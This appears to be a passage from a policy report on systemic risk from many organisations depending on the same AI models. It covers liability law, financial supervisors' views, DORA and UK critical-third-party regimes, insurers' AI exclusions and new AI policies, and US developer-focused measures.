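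When different companies' models make similar errors, a patient who receives a wrong dose may not know which company to sue unless the medical record identifies the model. American courts faced the same problem with DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that later harmed some of their daughters. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed claims against makers in proportion to their market share. The EU directive has no such rule, so a claimant would have to rely on national law. Requiring medical records to name the model and its version would be simpler, and would also help officials spot similar errors across models.

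The directive doesn't allow claims for discrimination or purely financial loss alone, which are among the harms that worry people about monoculture. An applicant whom every employer rejects because of the same screening model would therefore have to rely on another law.

Liability also does little to correct the externality described earlier. It makes a developer compensate the patients its model injures, but a clinic that buys the most popular tool still pays nothing for raising the chance that it and its neighbours will close at the same time.

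### Five sources of systemic risk in finance

Financial supervisors already have the job of looking beyond single firms. The EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 crisis to watch over the financial system as a whole. Its scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, started from five known sources of systemic risk and asked which features of AI could make each one worse. Some of their answers are:

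| Source | What it means for a bank | How AI could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | It owes money on demand but has lent it for years | Investors find a flaw in a popular model and all rush to undo what it advised |
| Common exposure | It holds the same assets as other banks | Firms with similar models take similar positions |
| Interconnectedness | Its failure would hurt other firms | A few AI providers become hubs that connect many firms |
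| Lack of substitutes | Few others could do its job | Leaving a failed AI provider is slow and costly |
| Borrowing and feedback | Debt makes booms and busts bigger | Similar and faster reactions strengthen the cycle |

Cecchetti and colleagues consider eleven existing features of AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems adds to all five sources of risk, while the concentration of providers and the similarity of their models each add to four. But a feature that adds to two sources could do more harm than one that adds to four, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out. Their table reflects informed judgement and is a good checklist for a supervisor, but it can't show whether AI has made a crisis more likely.

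Their main conclusion is that existing tools are probably sufficient if supervisors adjust them. Banks might need more capital for computer failures and cyberattacks, and more cash in case depositors withdraw money faster. Central banks might have to lend more quickly and to more kinds of firms. Exchanges might need to use circuit breakers more often and in more markets to halt trading when a price moves too far.

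Circuit breakers would address the synchronised selling in Kohli's simulation, but they can also cause it. The report cites research showing that prices become much more volatile as they approach the limit that triggers a halt. An AI agent that expects a halt has a reason to sell first, and if many agents make the same calculation, they could all sell earlier.

Three of the other proposals are more specific to AI:

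- Labels would tell customers when and how a financial product uses AI.
- AI providers would have to bear some of the losses from failures, which the report calls "skin in the game".
- Firms would have to show that they understand the AI they use.

Labels might help savers choose a fund, but the label "this fund uses AI" gives no information about correlated failure. A label that named the model and its version would be more useful, because a supervisor could add up how much money depends on each one. Making providers share the losses would give them a reason to prevent failures, but it requires clear rules on who is responsible for what an AI system does, and the advisers say those rules don't exist yet.

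The report also makes a large exception to its optimistic conclusion. It says that the concentration of providers and the similarity of models, the two central problems in the debate about correlated failure, "may require fundamental changes" beyond today's rules for banks. The existing tools therefore look sufficient mainly for protecting banks once an AI failure has started to cause losses, and less so for preventing the failure from reaching many banks at once.

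The EU's systemic-risk authorities have no power over AI developers, which aren't financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. The authorities can require a bank to hold more capital if it uses AI badly, but they can't require a developer to release its updates gradually.

Supervisors may come to share the same weaknesses. Cecchetti and colleagues expect them to need AI to keep up with the firms they oversee, and would prefer them to build their own systems. If a supervisor and a bank both check a loan book with the same commercial model, they may both miss the same bad loans. (The report's executive summary began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, which the advisers then edited extensively.)

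### A warning to the G20

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers in August 2026 as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). He warned that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and undermine confidence across the financial system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*).

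In Bailey's account, AI helps an attacker find a flaw in software that many banks share, so a bank could suffer without using AI itself. This danger differs from a bank's own model giving wrong answers, but the attack would still be a common-cause failure, with the shared software as the weak point.

Bailey also expected firms to face more security flaws and to repair them faster. Seers, reporting for Reuters, notes concern that testing and recovery may not adapt safely to that pace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that the letter's advice included being able to rebuild essential systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. The advice also included preparing for disruption to several firms at once or to a technology they share.

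According to the FSB's (2026) summary, Bailey also asked for support for the safe release of models and for more resilience among critical suppliers. He thought that many countries lacked systems for managing the release of advanced models, and that differences between countries could become a weakness. The second concern seems plausible, since a bank in a well-prepared country can still depend on a supplier in a badly prepared one.

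The letter shows that AI now ranks high among the worries of people whose job is to prevent financial crises, but it doesn't measure the risk. Central bankers are expected to warn about dangers early, and they face more criticism for missing a crisis than for predicting one that never comes. Judging whether their concern is proportionate would require data on how many banks share each supplier and how long they could operate without it.

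### Supervising the suppliers

The EU has started to collect such data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services. Supervisors can then designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They consider how much damage its failure would do, which firms and essential activities depend on it, and how easily those firms could replace it. These criteria resemble those behind the importance score for banks described earlier.

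The three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets first collected financial firms' registers, then designated 19 technology suppliers as critical in November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the list as a mix of large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and specialised financial technology providers.

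No dedicated AI developer is on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that such companies would probably qualify in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps lead the oversight, said that some had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable for adding them.

Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury designates critical third parties and three regulators oversee them. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) gives the reason: many firms rely on the same services, so one failure could affect several firms or markets at once. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, and the Treasury announced five more on 17 November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three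 more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

| Regime | Designated so far | Dedicated AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU (DORA) | 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | None |
| UK (critical third parties) | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 | None |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are not dedicated AI companies, but they train their own models and sell other companies' models through their clouds. A supervisor may therefore already be able to ask about some of the AI that banks use. But British oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on, not the supplier's whole business, so an AI model would have to form part of one of those services to be covered.

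Of the existing rules, these regimes come closest to the systemic view. They first consider how many firms depend on a supplier, and a small supplier can qualify if nobody could replace it. They also fit AI's layers fairly well because, as Business Quarter notes, financial firms must consider the model's developer even when they contract only with another software company. The registers could eventually show, for example, that eight of ten vendors rent the same model, which the surveys described earlier could not.

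But both regimes focus on keeping services running. Cecchetti and colleagues object that DORA doesn't consider the systemic risks that technology suppliers themselves create. A model that never goes down but underestimates the debts of every building company could pass an inspection of its data centres and backups. And a supervisor who examines each developer separately might never compare their models, even if both make the same mistake. Asking both models the same test questions would cost very little and fill part of this gap.

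The supervisors' powers are also limited. They can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and, in some cases, impose financial penalties on a supplier. If a supplier ignores a serious problem, the last resort under DORA is to make financial firms stop using it, which would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, although the list includes some of their European subsidiaries.

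Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by DORA's first annual report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). That share could easily overstate how many separate failures start with suppliers, or understate the harm those failures do. If 60 banks each had a failure of their own, one supplier's failure hit another 30, and every affected bank filed a report, suppliers would account for 30 of 90 reports but only one of 61 separate events. That one event could still do more harm than the other 60 together, because 30 banks would be in trouble on the same day.

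### Why insurers fear many claims at once

An insurer has to think about correlated failure because it pays for the losses. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies against AI errors, and each customer has a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in any year. It should expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $13 million only about once in 600 years, so a modest reserve is enough.

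Now suppose all the customers use the same model, and their claims come from a flaw that appears once in a hundred years. The average is still $10 million a year, but in the year the flaw appears, the insurer owes $1 billion. Premiums that cover the average would take a century to raise that much.

An insurer can handle a single $50 million claim much more easily than many claims at once. The policy caps the payout, and the insurer can pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Reinsurers cope with huge losses by covering events that rarely coincide, such as a hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan. A faulty update to a popular AI model could reach customers in both places on the same night, so spreading coverage across regions would protect reinsurers less.

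When an insurer sells twice as many policies covering independent risks, its total yearly claims become more predictable relative to its premiums. It gets no such benefit from selling twice as many policies to users of the same AI model, and its loss in the worst year doubles.

An insurer may not know how exposed it is to AI failures. Most ordinary business policies were written before the current generation of AI and don't mention it, so they might cover AI failures even though the insurer charged no premium for that risk. Insurers had this problem with malicious software. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that it did not.

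### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Berkley's exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professionals, applies to claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it could leave a company without cover for a claim because an employee had drafted a letter with a chatbot.

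Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced milder options in January 2026. One form excludes generative AI from general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another excludes it only for harms such as defamation. Both forms are optional for insurers, so their existence doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

New insurance policies have also appeared. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began to offer similar cover through the Lloyd's market in London. Armilla tests a model first, and the policy pays if the model later gets worse and causes a loss. For example, if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting loss.

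This contract takes the product view, so the test can't show whether 300 customers' chatbots will get worse together. The insurer can manage that risk by limiting its total exposure to each model. If it can afford to lose $100 million in one event, and each policy pays up to $1 million, it should insure at most 100 customers using any one model. If three models share a cloud whose failure would trigger the policies, the limit of 100 applies to all three together.

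To apply such a limit, an insurer has to ask every customer which AI models and cloud providers they use. Insurers could therefore have better records of these dependencies than most regulators do, though they would have a commercial reason to keep the records private.

The exclusions do not prove that the danger is large, even though insurers have money at stake. An insurer may refuse a risk because it expects heavy losses or because it does not know what to charge. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers excluded terrorism until Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses. Those exclusions reflected the insurers' uncertainty and were poor evidence of how many attacks would follow. AI exclusions probably reflect both reasons, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each one matters. Berkley's broad wording seems to reflect uncertainty more than expected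 losses, since an insurer that knew which uses of AI were dangerous could exclude only those.

New insurance against AI failure can itself create systemic risk. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that authorities should monitor insurers that sell protection against AI, in case the risk becomes large and concentrated in a few of them. They describe how, by 2008, AIG had built connections throughout the financial system that were mostly invisible, even to the firms it dealt with. If one insurer covered most of a country's hospitals against the same model's failure, it might be unable to pay all the claims, and the hospitals could lose their AI and their insurance at the same time.

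Exclusions leave the loss with the clinic or the patient, who usually can't spread it. A clinic that notices the new exclusion in its policy has a stronger reason to keep a fallback. Zurich and St. Gallen suggest joint public and private schemes, which would move part of the largest losses to taxpayers. Taxpayers would then have a good claim to know which organisations depend on which models.

### American measures

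The main American measures of late 2026 follow a developer-centred version of the product view. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

An auditor working inside one company can check its tests and security. Finding the errors that different companies' models share takes a comparison between companies, which the reported terms do not require. If several companies hired the same auditor, that firm would be well placed to make the comparison, provided their contracts allowed it. But any gap in its checklist would then affect every company's audit.

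The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The liability rule would partly address Leicht's worry that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. But the measures the article describes all apply to developers and their models, and none would count how many hospitals use a model or require a hospital to have a fallback.

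The bill would also let the government block dangerous models. Before blocking one already in wide use, an official would need to know which essential services run on it and how long each would take to switch. A register like the one DORA requires of banks could provide the list of services.
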